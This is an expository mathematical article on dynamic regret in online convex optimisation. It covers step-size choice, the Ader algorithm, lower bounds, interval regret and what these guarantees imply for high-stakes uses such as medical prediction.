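# Dynamic regret: learning in changing environments and what its guarantees mean for high-stakes deployment

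## How regret is measured when the environment changes

Dynamic regret measures performance in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms which learn and act at the same time. It is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of a sequence of decisions that may change over time. An older measure, static regret, compares the algorithm with a single fixed decision, which can be a poor benchmark once prices, patients or users change. Much of the theory consists of theorems that bound, under certain assumptions, how far the algorithm's total loss can exceed that of the changing sequence. These bounds apply to total loss, so it is harder to say whether they protect a person who relies on one particular decision, and the answer depends on details of the definitions.

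### The protocol

Online learning runs in rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$, where $T$ is the horizon. In round $t$, the learner (the algorithm) picks a decision $x_t$ from a set of allowed decisions and suffers a loss $f_t(x_t)$, which is larger for worse decisions. It then observes some information about $f_t$, which it can use to pick $x_{t+1}$. There is no separate training phase, so early mistakes count towards the total loss.

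Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, set up the setting that much later work uses. The learner knows the set of allowed decisions in advance but must choose one each round before seeing that round's cost function. One of his motivating examples was farm production, where the farmer learns what a crop is worth only after growing it.

The protocol does not specify where the losses come from. They may be random, or an opponent, called the adversary, may choose them to hurt the learner. Assuming an adversary mostly means requiring a guarantee to hold for every possible sequence of losses.

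What the learner observes makes a large difference. Under full-information feedback, it sees the loss of every available decision. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the decision it took, so if it keeps choosing A, it cannot notice that B's loss has fallen. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a program that must assign one of ten labels. With full feedback the program learns the correct label, while with bandit feedback it learns only whether its own label was right. He also describes a less clear-cut case, a spam filter that gets corrections only on the mail it lets through.

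### From a fixed comparator to a moving one

A total loss means little by itself, because some sequences are harder than others. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a comparator. Static regret takes the best single decision in hindsight:

$$\text{static regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Orabona introduces static regret with a guessing game. In each round the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, then sees the true number, and its loss is the squared difference. If it always guesses the average of the numbers so far, its static regret over $T$ rounds is at most $4 + 4\ln T$, even if an adversary chooses the numbers. For 1,000 rounds, this bound is less than 32.

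This guarantee is less useful when the numbers drift. Suppose the true number rises steadily from near 0 to 1, so that the loss from guessing $x$ in round $t$ of $T$ is $(x - t/T)^2$. *Lecture 19*, a set of course notes by Wang and Amani Geshnigani (2020), uses this sequence to show how weak the fixed comparator can be. Over 1,000 rounds, the best fixed guess, about one half, loses about 83, and the running average loses about 84. The running average's static regret is below 1, yet by the last round it is guessing 0.5 when the answer is 1. A learner that repeated the previous number would lose about 0.001 in total after its first guess.

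Dynamic regret removes the restriction to a fixed comparator. For any sequence of allowed decisions $u_1, \dots, u_T$,

$$\text{dynamic regret}(u_1, \dots, u_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[ f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t) \bigr].$$

Setting all the $u_t$ equal to the best fixed decision gives static regret back. At the other extreme, the comparator can be the best decision of each separate round, $x_t^* \in \arg\min_x f_t(x)$, which gives worst-case dynamic regret:

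$$\text{worst-case dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[ f_t(x_t) - f_t(x_t^*) \bigr].$$

No comparator sequence has a lower total loss than this one, so worst-case dynamic regret is never smaller than the static kind.

Static regret can be zero even when dynamic regret is large. In a 1,000-round problem with two actions, action A has a loss of 0 per round and action B a loss of 1 for the first 500 rounds, and then the losses swap. A learner that always plays A has a total loss of 500. Always playing B would give the same total, so the learner's static regret is 0, even though it chooses the wrong action in each of the last 500 rounds. Playing A for 500 rounds and then B would give a total loss of 0, so the learner's dynamic regret against that sequence is 500. This learner behaves like a locked model, a deployed model that nobody updates.

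Suppose a learner with full information plays whichever action had the lower loss in the previous round. It errs in round 501, and possibly in round 1, when there is no previous round to use. Its dynamic regret is therefore at most 2. Its static regret is −498 or lower, because every fixed action has a much higher total loss.

The best fixed decision can be wrong in every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give an example where the loss is $x^2$ for the first half of the horizon and $x^2 - 2x$ for the second. The best decision is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed decision is 1/2, which loses 1/4 more than the best decision in every round, or $T/4$ in total. An algorithm that matched this fixed decision exactly would have the same $T/4$ of excess loss.

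### Why unlimited change defeats every learner

It is tempting to conclude that worst-case dynamic regret, being the most demanding, is the right thing to minimise. An example from Wang and Amani Geshnigani shows the trouble. In every round a fair coin decides whether the loss is $(x-1)^2$ or $(x+1)^2$, and the learner must pick $x$, between −1 and 1, before the toss. Its expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 1,$$

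which is at least 1 for every choice of $x$. The best decision of each separate round costs 0. So every learner has an expected worst-case dynamic regret of at least $T$, including one that knows exactly how the coin works.

If the regret averages at least $T$ over all runs of coin tosses, then at least one run gives the learner regret of $T$ or more, and an adversary can choose that run. No algorithm can avoid this when nothing limits how much the environment changes, so any useful bound on dynamic regret has to depend on how much the comparator or the losses move.

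The example also shows how noise can inflate worst-case dynamic regret. In one sense the environment never changes, because the same coin governs every round and 0 is always the sensible decision. A learner that always plays 0 has an expected static regret of 1 over any horizon, but a worst-case dynamic regret of $T$. For this reason, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* that the worst-case measure is often too pessimistic, and that minimising it can mean fitting the noise. They prefer bounds that hold for every comparator sequence at once, which they call universal dynamic regret. One can apply such a bound to a sequence that follows real changes and ignores the coin.

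Suppose a model gives 100 similar patients a 5% risk of death, and five of them die. Its total squared loss is 4.75. A comparator that predicted every outcome correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0, so the model's worst-case dynamic regret is 4.75. This regret is not evidence that the model is out of date, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same information would have incurred it too.

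### Three measures of change

The first measure is the path length, the total distance that the comparator travels:

$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert.$$

The variation budget $V_T$ instead limits how far the loss functions themselves move, taking the largest change at any decision in each round:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \sup_{x} \lvert f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x) \rvert \le V_T.$$

The simplest measure counts switches, the rounds in which the comparator differs from the previous round's. When the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) treats the number of switches as equivalent to path length. If each action is written as a list of probabilities with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and path length is the sum of the absolute differences between consecutive comparators, each switch adds exactly 2.

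Path length and variation, however, can disagree completely. Jadbabaie, Rakhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Online Optimization*, give two small cases, one in each direction. In one, two actions take turns at being better, by a margin of only $1/T$. In the other, the losses of two actions are −1/2 and 0 in even rounds and 0 and 1/2 in odd rounds, so both losses jump up and down together while the first action stays ahead. With 1,000 rounds, and the per-round best action as comparator, the numbers are these:

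| Case | Switches | Path length | Total variation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap once, halfway | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two actions alternate, margin 1/1,000 | 999 | 1,998 | about 1 |
| Both losses jump by 1/2, same action always best | 0 | 0 | 499.5 |

In the alternating case, the path length is very large, even though a learner that chose wrongly in all 1,000 rounds would lose only 1 more than the ideal. No decision ever needs to change in the last case, but the variation is still very large. Jadbabaie and colleagues conclude that a bound based on only one of these measures can be needlessly loose, and they design an algorithm whose guarantee depends on the smaller of the two.

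A short argument shows how a limit on variation turns into a guarantee. Suppose the learner sees the whole loss function, without noise, and plays the best decision of the previous round. Write $\delta_t$ for the largest change in the loss function between rounds $t-1$ and $t$. Then

$$f_t(x_{t-1}^*) \le f_{t-1}(x_{t-1}^*) + \delta_t \le f_{t-1}(x_t^*) + \delta_t \le f_t(x_t^*) + 2\delta_t.$$

The outer steps use the limit on change, and the middle step holds because $x_{t-1}^*$ was the best decision for $f_{t-1}$. Summing over rounds gives a worst-case dynamic regret of at most $2V_T$ plus the regret from the first round. This bound is 3 for the halfway swap. For the last row of the table it is about 1,000, which is useless because the learner makes no mistakes after the first round.

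Noise and partial feedback make the problem harder. Besbes and colleagues study learners that see only noisy costs or gradients (the slopes of the loss), and find that some learner can still keep its regret growing more slowly than $T$ if the budget $V_T$ does. If $V_T$ is at least a fixed fraction of $T$, every learner's worst-case regret is too.

The same budget can allow one large break or constant small movements. In one of Besbes and colleagues' examples, the best decision moves by $t^{-1/2}$ in round $t$ and never settles, yet the budget is only of order $\sqrt{T}$, around 60 for 1,000 rounds. Someone also has to set the budget, and Wang and Amani Geshnigani remark that one can typically only assume that losses change slowly, not verify it. A bound in terms of path length does not require that assumption about the environment, but it becomes weak if the comparator of interest has moved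 a lot.

### What a sublinear bound promises

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Besbes and colleagues call a method with this property long-run-average optimal. The older name, "no-regret", is misleading because total regret may keep growing forever. If regret is $\sqrt{T}$, the total rises from about 32 after 1,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while the average falls from about 0.032 to 0.001.

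Average regret also doesn't show when the losses occur. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the comparator loses nothing. A regret of 32 over 1,000 rounds could then come from a loss of 0.032 in every round, or from no loss in 968 rounds and a loss of 1 in 32 consecutive rounds, perhaps right after a change. These outcomes are about equally bad for an advertising system, but not for a medical system whose 32 failures affect 32 patients in the same week. This is why some safety work bounds the total risk rather than the average, and why some theory measures regret separately on every interval of consecutive rounds.

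### Kinds of distribution shift

Work on deployed models usually describes change in terms of data rather than losses. Distribution shift is the general term for a change in the process that generates the data after a model has been trained. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital starts to receive older patients but the risk at each age does not change. Under label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent but each outcome still produces the same kind of inputs, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a new treatment lowers the risk for patients with a given test result.

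All of these affect the learner through the loss functions $f_t$, and a regret bound does not distinguish between them. But they place quite different demands on the learner. Covariate shift may leave the best model unchanged if that model is already right for every kind of patient, while concept shift generally changes it.

### What most of the bounds assume

Three assumptions recur throughout this theory, and deployment puts pressure on each of them.

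Losses are bounded because, as Si Salem explains, an adversary could otherwise inflict an arbitrarily large loss in the first round, before the learner has seen anything. Si Salem scales them to lie between 0 and 1. The scaling does no harm to the mathematics, but if 1 stands for a death and 0.001 for an unnecessary blood test, a regret of 1 can mean either one death or a thousand unnecessary blood tests.

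The learner is also assumed to observe its losses, or at least estimates that are right on average, soon enough to use them. Bandit feedback already weakens this assumption, and the spam filter weakens it further because the filter's decision determines whether anybody checks that decision. For a model that predicts death within a year, feedback can take up to a year to arrive.

Finally, dynamic regret doesn't account for the lasting effects of decisions. In Si Salem's setting, the adversary fixes all the losses at the start, so the learner can't alter them. Some results, including those of Besbes and colleagues, also allow an adversary that reacts to the learner's past decisions, but the regret formula still scores the comparator on the losses that actually occurred. If a wrong drug in round 10 leaves a patient sicker in round 11, the comparator is also scored on the sicker patient, although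 its own decision in round 10 would have prevented the harm. The lasting damage is added to both the learner's and the comparator's total loss and cancels out, so the learner's regret can stay small while the patient gets worse.

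## Gradient descent against a moving target

In the guessing game of the previous section, a learner that guessed the running average fell far behind the rising numbers, while a learner that repeated the last number kept up. Both learners use online gradient descent, which moves the guess after each round in the direction that reduces that round's loss. They differ only in how far they move it, and the algorithm's dynamic regret depends heavily on this step size.

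Write $g_t = \nabla f_t(x_t)$ for the gradient of the loss at the learner's decision, and $\eta$ for the step size. The update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}\left[x_t - \eta g_t\right],$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal{X}}$ replaces a point outside the decision set $\mathcal{X}$ by the nearest point inside it. With the squared loss of the guessing game, a step size of 1/2 gives the learner that repeats the last number. A step size of $1/(2t)$ in round $t$ gives the running average, which by round 1,000 moves by at most 1/1,000 whatever number comes up.

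### Deriving the bound

The derivation needs three assumptions. No two allowed decisions lie more than $D$ apart, no gradient is longer than $G$, and both the decision set and the losses are convex. For the set, this means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a loss, it means that the graph never falls below any of its tangents. (The losses used to train language models generally lack this property.)

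Zinkevich proved the original bound of this kind. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) restate it in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* and prove a more general version with a slightly better constant. The steps below follow their proof of the general version.

Because a convex loss lies above its tangent, the excess loss in round $t$ is at most what the tangent predicts:

$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t) \le \langle g_t, x_t - u_t \rangle.$$

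Now consider how the update changes the learner's distance from the comparator $u_t$. Projection onto a convex set never takes a point further from anything inside the set, so

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - u_t \rVert^2 \le \lVert x_t - \eta g_t - u_t \rVert^2 = \lVert x_t - u_t \rVert^2 - 2\eta \langle g_t, x_t - u_t \rangle + \eta^2 \lVert g_t \rVert^2.$$

Rearranging, and using $\lVert g_t \rVert \le G$, gives

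$$\langle g_t, x_t - u_t \rangle \le \frac{\lVert x_t - u_t \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t+1} - u_t \rVert^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

Whenever the learner loses much more than the comparator, its next step brings it closer to the comparator. If the comparator stays still, all the distances except the first and last cancel in the sum over all rounds, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

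A moving comparator spoils this cancellation. Round $t$ ends with the distance to $u_t$, but round $t+1$ begins with the distance to $u_{t+1}$. Exchanging one for the other costs at most

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - u_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t+1} - u_t \rVert^2 \le 2D \lVert u_{t+1} - u_t \rVert.$$

To see this, write the left side as $a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b)$. The two distances differ by no more than the comparator's move, and neither exceeds $D$. Summing over rounds, and dropping the final distance because it only helps, gives

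$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t)\right] \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{D P_T}{\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

The term $D^2/(2\eta)$ accounts for a bad starting point, $DP_T/\eta$ for the comparator's movement, and $\eta G^2 T/2$ for the learner's own steps. The algorithm never uses $u_t$, so the bound holds for every comparator sequence at once. In Zinkevich's version, as Zhang and colleagues restate it, the starting term is $7D^2/(4\eta)$ and the other two terms are the same.

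### Choosing the step size

Suppose $D = G = 1$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $P_T = 10$, which would happen, for example, if the comparator crossed the whole decision set ten times. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T} = 0.01$, a common choice when the comparator is fixed, the bound is $50 + 1{,}000 + 50 = 1{,}100$, and the 1,000 comes from the comparator's movement.

The step size that minimises the bound is

$$\eta^* = \sqrt{\frac{D^2 + 2DP_T}{G^2 T}}, \qquad \text{giving a regret of at most } G\sqrt{T(D^2 + 2DP_T)}.$$

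Here $\eta^*$ is about 0.046 and the bound is about $11 + 218 + 229 = 458$. For comparison, the largest possible regret in this problem is 10,000, or 1 per round.

A simple example shows why larger steps track better. Suppose a learner picks a number from 0 to 1 each round, and its loss is the distance to a target that jumps from one end to the other ten times. The gradient has length 1 until the learner reaches the target, so each round brings the learner closer by $\eta$. With steps of 0.01, the learner needs 100 rounds to cross and has a total loss of 50.5 per jump, or 505 over the ten jumps. With steps of 0.046, it needs 22 rounds and has a total loss of about 114 over the ten jumps. If each round is a patient, the slower learner is more than half the range away from the right decision for 50 patients after every jump, compared with 11 for the faster one.

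Larger steps increase the loss when the target doesn't move. Suppose the target stays at 1/2. The gradient has length 1 however close the learner gets, so unless the learner lands exactly on the target, it keeps stepping back and forth across it. Two consecutive losses then add up to $\eta$, an average of $\eta/2$ per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the total loss is 50 with steps of 0.01 and 229 with steps of 0.046. These totals equal the $\eta G^2T/2$ term in the bound.

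The step size also determines how much the target can move before the bound becomes useless. With the common step size, $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the bound reaches 10,000 at a path length of 99. With the best step size, it reaches 10,000 at a path length of about 5,000. In general, the common step size gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T}(1+P_T)$, which is sublinear only if $P_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. The best step size gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, which is sublinear whenever $P_T$ is sublinear.

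Choosing the best step size, however, requires knowing $P_T$ before the first round. Zhao and colleagues point out that $P_T$ remains unknown even after the last round. The bound covers every comparator sequence, each with its own path length, and the data don't determine which one is right.

### Running several step sizes at once

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Ader (for "adaptive learning for dynamic environment"), removes the need to choose a step size. It runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before. For the bound derived above and the same numbers, nine copies are enough, with steps of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 2.56. Whatever the path length, one of these steps is within a factor of two of the best one. A million rounds would need only twelve copies.

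In every round Ader plays a weighted average of the copies' decisions. It then updates the weight $w_t^i$ of each copy $i$ according to the loss of that copy's own decision $x_t^i$:

$$w_{t+1}^i = \frac{w_t^i \, e^{-\alpha f_t(x_t^i)}}{\sum_j w_t^j \, e^{-\alpha f_t(x_t^j)}}.$$

If losses lie in a range of width $c$, Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = \sqrt{8/(Tc^2)}$, which is about 0.028 for $c = 1$. If one copy's loss is 1 higher than another's in a round, its weight therefore falls by about 3% relative to the other's. The starting weights favour small steps, and the copy with step 0.01 begins with 56% of the total weight.

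Ader's regret is the regret of any one copy plus whatever Ader loses relative to that copy. The bound derived above covers the copy. Zhang and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most

$$\frac{c\sqrt{2T}}{4}\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{w_1^i}\right).$$

This uses convexity again, because the loss of an average decision is at most the average of the losses. With a path length of 10, the copy with step 0.04 has a bound of 462.5 and the weighting adds about 120, so Ader's regret is at most 582. The table repeats the calculation for other path lengths.

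| Path length | Step 0.01 | Step 0.046 | Best step for that path length | Ader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 240 | 100 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 458 | 458 | 582 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 2,422 | 1,418 | 1,580 |

Ader is close to the best in every row, though never the best, and it does not need the path length $P_T$ in advance. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ for every comparator sequence.

The basic version needs a gradient for each copy in every round, which takes a lot of computation when the losses are complicated. An improved version replaces the loss with its tangent at the decision Ader played, so one gradient serves all the copies. This doubles the bound on the regret added by weighting the copies but leaves the rate unchanged. The user must still supply $D$, $G$ and $T$ in advance.

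Ader can also use predictable changes in the environment. Following Hall and Willett, Zhang and colleagues let each copy apply a given model of the change after its gradient step. The path length then measures only how far the comparator departs from the model. If the target rises by 1/1,000 every round, a model that adds 1/1,000 reduces the path length to zero.

### No algorithm can do better in general

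Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the rate. For any algorithm and any limit $\tau$ between 0 and $TD$ on the path length, there are convex losses and a comparator sequence within the limit for which the regret is at least of order $G\sqrt{T(D^2 + D\tau)}$.

Their proof cuts the horizon into blocks, arranged so that nothing learned in one block helps in the next. For a path length of 10, it uses ten blocks of 1,000 rounds and keeps the comparator fixed within each. The comparator then moves at most nine times, by at most 1 each time, so its path length stays below 10. Earlier work had shown that, on a ball of diameter $D$, an adversary can force a static regret of $\tfrac{1}{2}GD\sqrt{L}$ over $L$ rounds, which is about 15.8 per block. Over ten blocks this adds up to 158, so the bound of 458 for the best step size is within a factor of three of the least regret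 any learner can guarantee.

In the worst case, then, even an ideal learner incurs some regret for every change. Better algorithms can reduce that regret towards 16 per block in this example.

### Curved and smooth losses

The lower bound is for convex losses in general, and these include losses that are simply straight lines. Curved losses allow lower regret. A loss is strongly convex if it rises above its tangents at least quadratically:

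$$f_t(u) \ge f_t(x) + \langle \nabla f_t(x), u - x \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert u - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{for some } \lambda > 0.$$

A related condition, exp-concavity, requires $e^{-\alpha f_t}$ to be concave for some $\alpha > 0$. The logarithmic loss of a probability forecast satisfies it.

For both kinds of loss, Baby and Wang proved in 2021 that a dynamic regret of order $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$ is possible, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $P_T = 10$, the formula gives 100, against 332 for $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. These formulas leave out constants, which can be large. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baby and Wang's bound for exp-concave losses grew with the number $d$ of parameters as $d^{23/6}$, later improved to $d^{10/3}$. With ten parameters, the improved factor is about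 2,150, so the bound is tighter than the $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ one only over extremely long horizons.

Smoothness helps in a different way. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes only gradually from one decision to the next. Zhao and colleagues exploit this by using the previous round's gradient as a guess at the next one. The learner takes a step on the guess before it plays, so it pays mainly for the difference between the guess and the truth. If the losses are also non-negative, their algorithms Sword and Sword++ have a dynamic regret of order

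$$\sqrt{(1 + P_T + \min\{\text{gradient variation}, F_T\})(1 + P_T)}.$$

Gradient variation is the sum of the squares of the largest changes in the gradient between rounds, and $F_T$ is the comparator's total loss. Neither grows faster than $T$, so the rate is never worse than Ader's, and it is much better if either quantity is small.

$F_T$ can be small even when outcomes are noisy. The previous section's calibrated model would have a total squared loss of 475 over 10,000 patients with a 5% risk of death. With a path length of 10, the formula then gives about 73 instead of 332. Rare outcomes thus improve the guarantee on the total, but not for the patients who die, because a model can have a small total loss while being badly wrong about exactly those patients.

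### Regret on every interval

These bounds all limit total regret over the whole horizon, so an algorithm can meet them and still react slowly at a particular moment. Ader's weights, for example, reflect all losses since the first round. Suppose the target stays at 1/2 for 5,000 rounds, with every copy stepping back and forth around it. The copy with step 0.01 then holds about 84% of the weight, the copy with step 0.02 about 14% and the copy with step 0.04 about 2%. If the target jumps in the next round, Ader at first moves only slightly faster than its slowest copy.

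Interval regret addresses this by measuring static regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds. For an interval $I$ it is

$$\sum_{t \in I} f_t(x_t) - \min_{z \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{t \in I} f_t(z),$$

and a guarantee has to hold for all intervals at once. The learner that always played action A had a static regret of 0 over 1,000 rounds, but its regret on the last 500 was 500. For convex losses, the best achievable interval regret is of order $\sqrt{\lvert I \rvert}$, where $\lvert I \rvert$ is the number of rounds in the interval, up to factors logarithmic in $T$. For strongly convex losses it is of order $\log \lvert I \rvert$.

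This is closer to what a person affected by the decisions would want. A total regret of 32 allowed 32 complete failures in a row, but an interval regret bound of exactly $\sqrt{\lvert I \rvert}$ would limit regret on those rounds to less than 6. The protection weakens as the interval shrinks, and for a single round the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss is always between 0 and 1.

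If an algorithm has low regret on every interval, we can bound its regret against a moving comparator by cutting the horizon into short intervals and treating the comparator as fixed on each. In general, this argument gives a rate of $T^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}$, well above $\sqrt{TP_T}$. Suppose the comparator moves a total of 10 units over 10,000 rounds, and we use 100 intervals of 100 rounds. The interval regrets add up to about $100 \times \sqrt{100} = 1{,}000$. Treating the comparator as fixed can add up to 1,000 more, because each unit of movement can affect up to 100 rounds. By comparison, $\sqrt{TP_T}$ is 316 here.

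Many researchers expected a better argument to close the gap. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, prove that none exists in general. They construct losses and decisions for which the regret on every interval is within the optimal rate, while the dynamic regret is not:

| Losses | Best possible dynamic regret | Dynamic regret in the counterexample |
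|---|---|---|
| Convex | $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$: 332 | $P_T^{2/5}T^{3/5}$: 631 |
| Strongly convex and exp-concave | $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$: 100 | $P_T^{3/5}T^{2/5}$: 158 |

The gap is more a theoretical problem than a serious practical one. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $P_T = 10$ as before, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about a factor of two for convex losses and grows only with the tenth root of $T/P_T$.

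The difficulty comes from the shape of the decision set, which is a ball in the convex counterexample. When a comparator moves along the edge of a disc, always at the best point for the current loss, a fixed decision that stands in for it over a short arc incurs slightly more loss, by an amount that grows with the square of the arc's length. Shorter intervals reduce this extra loss but increase the total interval regret, and longer intervals do the opposite. Wang, Zhao and Zhou show that no way of dividing the horizon keeps both small. They also show that adding up interval guarantees, with suitable weights, is the strongest argument available when nothing else is known about the algorithm.

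When the set has flat sides and corners and the losses are linear, an interval guarantee does imply a dynamic regret guarantee. Luo and Schapire had already proved this in 2015 for a learner that spreads probability over a fixed list of actions. For round sets, the result shows that an interval guarantee alone is not enough to rule out poor dynamic regret, but it doesn't show that any particular algorithm in use has this problem.

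### A wrapper that repairs the gap

Wang, Zhao and Zhou show how to get optimal dynamic regret from an interval-regret algorithm after all. If the decision set lies in a ball of diameter $D$, their wrapper runs the interval algorithm on a ball of twice that diameter. The algorithm proposes a point $y_t$. The learner plays the nearest allowed decision, $x_t$, and observes the gradient there. If the gradient suggests that moving further outside the set would reduce the loss, the wrapper removes the component in that direction. It then passes the corrected gradient $d_t$ to the interval algorithm as a linear loss, $h_t(y) = \langle d_t, y \rangle$.

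The correction ensures that, for every allowed $u_t$,

$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t) \le h_t(y_t) - h_t(u_t).$$

Low regret on the artificial losses therefore means low regret on the real ones, even though the learner only ever plays allowed decisions.

The extra room is useful because a fixed comparator outside the set can make up for not moving. Suppose the comparator travels a distance $P_I$ over an interval and ends at $u_n$. Let $M$ be the largest norm that the running sum of corrected gradients, $d_1 + \dots + d_m$, reaches before the interval ends, and let $m$ be the round where it does. Staying at $u_n$ throughout then gives a total loss at most $M P_I$ higher than following the comparator. We can split the interval after round $m$ and, for the rounds up to $m$, shift the fixed comparator a distance $P_I$ from $u_n$ in the direction opposite to that sum. This lowers its total loss by exactly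 $M P_I$, which cancels the extra loss from staying at $u_n$.

If $P_I \le D/2$, the shifted point still lies in the larger ball, so the interval guarantee applies to it. We can therefore cut the horizon into at most $1 + 2P_T/D$ intervals, each with at most two pieces, which gives at most 42 pieces in the running example. The interval regrets of $K$ pieces add up to order $\sqrt{KT}$, so the dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Running the algorithm does not require knowing $P_T$, because we cut the horizon only in the proof.

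For curved losses, the wrapper adds a quadratic term to $h_t$. The shifted comparators then leave a small error, which the proof controls by dividing the horizon into shorter intervals. The rates are of order $1 + T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$ for strongly convex losses and $d + d^{2/3}T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$ for exp-concave ones. The wrapper works for any bounded, closed convex set, whereas earlier efficient algorithms that kept their decisions inside the set reached the optimal rate for exp-concave losses only when the set was a box, with separate limits on each parameter.

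### From a drifting comparator to one that jumps

Wang, Yang and colleagues reach similar rates with an argument that makes it easier to see where the exponents 1/3 and 2/3 come from. They start instead from switching regret, which compares the learner with a sequence that is constant except for a limited number of jumps. For strongly convex losses, an existing algorithm keeps this regret proportional to the number of constant stretches, up to logarithmic factors. To use this result, they need to replace a drifting comparator with one that jumps.

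The obvious replacement stays put until the comparator is more than $\varepsilon$ away, then jumps to it. It jumps at most $P_T/\varepsilon$ times, but it can be off by $\varepsilon$ in every round, which can add as much as $G\varepsilon$ to each round's loss. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance the number of jumps against the total added loss gives a bound of order $\sqrt{TP_T}$, no better than the bound for losses without curvature.

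Wang, Yang and colleagues make the jumps random. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the comparator moves by 0.01. With probability 10%, the replacement jumps to a point 0.1 ahead of the comparator's previous position, and otherwise it stays where it is, so its average position also moves by 0.01. In every round, the replacement's average position equals the comparator's, and its average squared distance from the comparator is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Over the whole horizon, it makes at most $P_T/\varepsilon$ jumps on average.

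Errors in opposite directions now cancel in the linear part of the loss, leaving only the quadratic part, which is of order $\varepsilon^2$ per round. The regret is therefore of order

$$\frac{P_T}{\varepsilon} + T\varepsilon^2,$$

and $\varepsilon = (P_T/T)^{1/3}$ makes both terms equal to $T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$. With the usual numbers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and each term is 100.

The random sequence exists only in the proof, so the learner never has to generate it. Because the sequence can leave the decision set, this method also uses a larger ball and corrected gradients. For general convex losses, the corrected losses are linear, with no quadratic part, and the method again gives the $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ bound. For exp-concave losses, the dependence on the number of parameters drops to $d^{2/3}$. With ten parameters, this is a factor of about 4.6, down from 2,150.

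Both 2026 papers are recent preprints that disclose help from language models. Wang, Zhao and Zhou used GPT-5.6 Pro in developing the lower bound for linear losses, and Wang, Yang and colleagues credit GPT-6 Astra with helping to find the random sequence. The two papers reach the achievable rates by different arguments, so each supports the other on those rates, but the counterexamples come only from the paper by Wang, Zhao and Zhou.

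### Dynamic regret as static regret in a larger space

For linear losses, dynamic regret can even be rewritten as static regret. Jacobsen and Orabona (2024), in *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization*, stack the whole comparator sequence into one long vector, $\tilde{u} = (u_1, \dots, u_T)$. With one parameter and 10,000 rounds, this is a single point with 10,000 coordinates. The loss in round $t$ involves only the $t$-th block of the vector, and the learner plays only that block, $x_t$, of its own long vector $\tilde{x}_t$. If $\tilde{g}_t$ has $g_t$ in block $t$ and zeros elsewhere, then in every round

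$$\langle \tilde{g}_t, \tilde{x}_t - \tilde{u} \rangle = \langle g_t, x_t - u_t \rangle.$$

Summing both sides over all rounds gives static regret against the fixed point $\tilde{u}$ on the left and dynamic regret on the right. For other convex losses, the tangent inequality from the start of the derivation gives an upper bound instead of an equality.

This doesn't make the problem easier. Static bounds grow with the length of the comparator vector, and a constant sequence of 10,000 ones has an ordinary length of 100. The usual bound would multiply this by another factor of $\sqrt{T} = 100$, giving a useless bound of 10,000. The designer therefore has to choose a different measure of length that is small for sequences that move little. This choice also changes the measured size of the gradients, so reducing the comparator's length can make the gradients larger.

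Jacobsen and Orabona use this trade-off to prove that, when the decision set is unbounded, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $\sqrt{T \sum_t \lVert u_t - u_{t+1} \rVert^2}$ for arbitrary comparator sequences. Such a guarantee would be a large improvement for comparators that move in many small steps. If a comparator covers a distance of 10 in 10,000 steps of 0.001, the squares of its steps add up to only 0.01, so the regret would be about 10, far below the 332 from the path length. But the measure of length that produces the squared steps gives the gradients so much weight that the resulting bound grows at least as fast as $T$.

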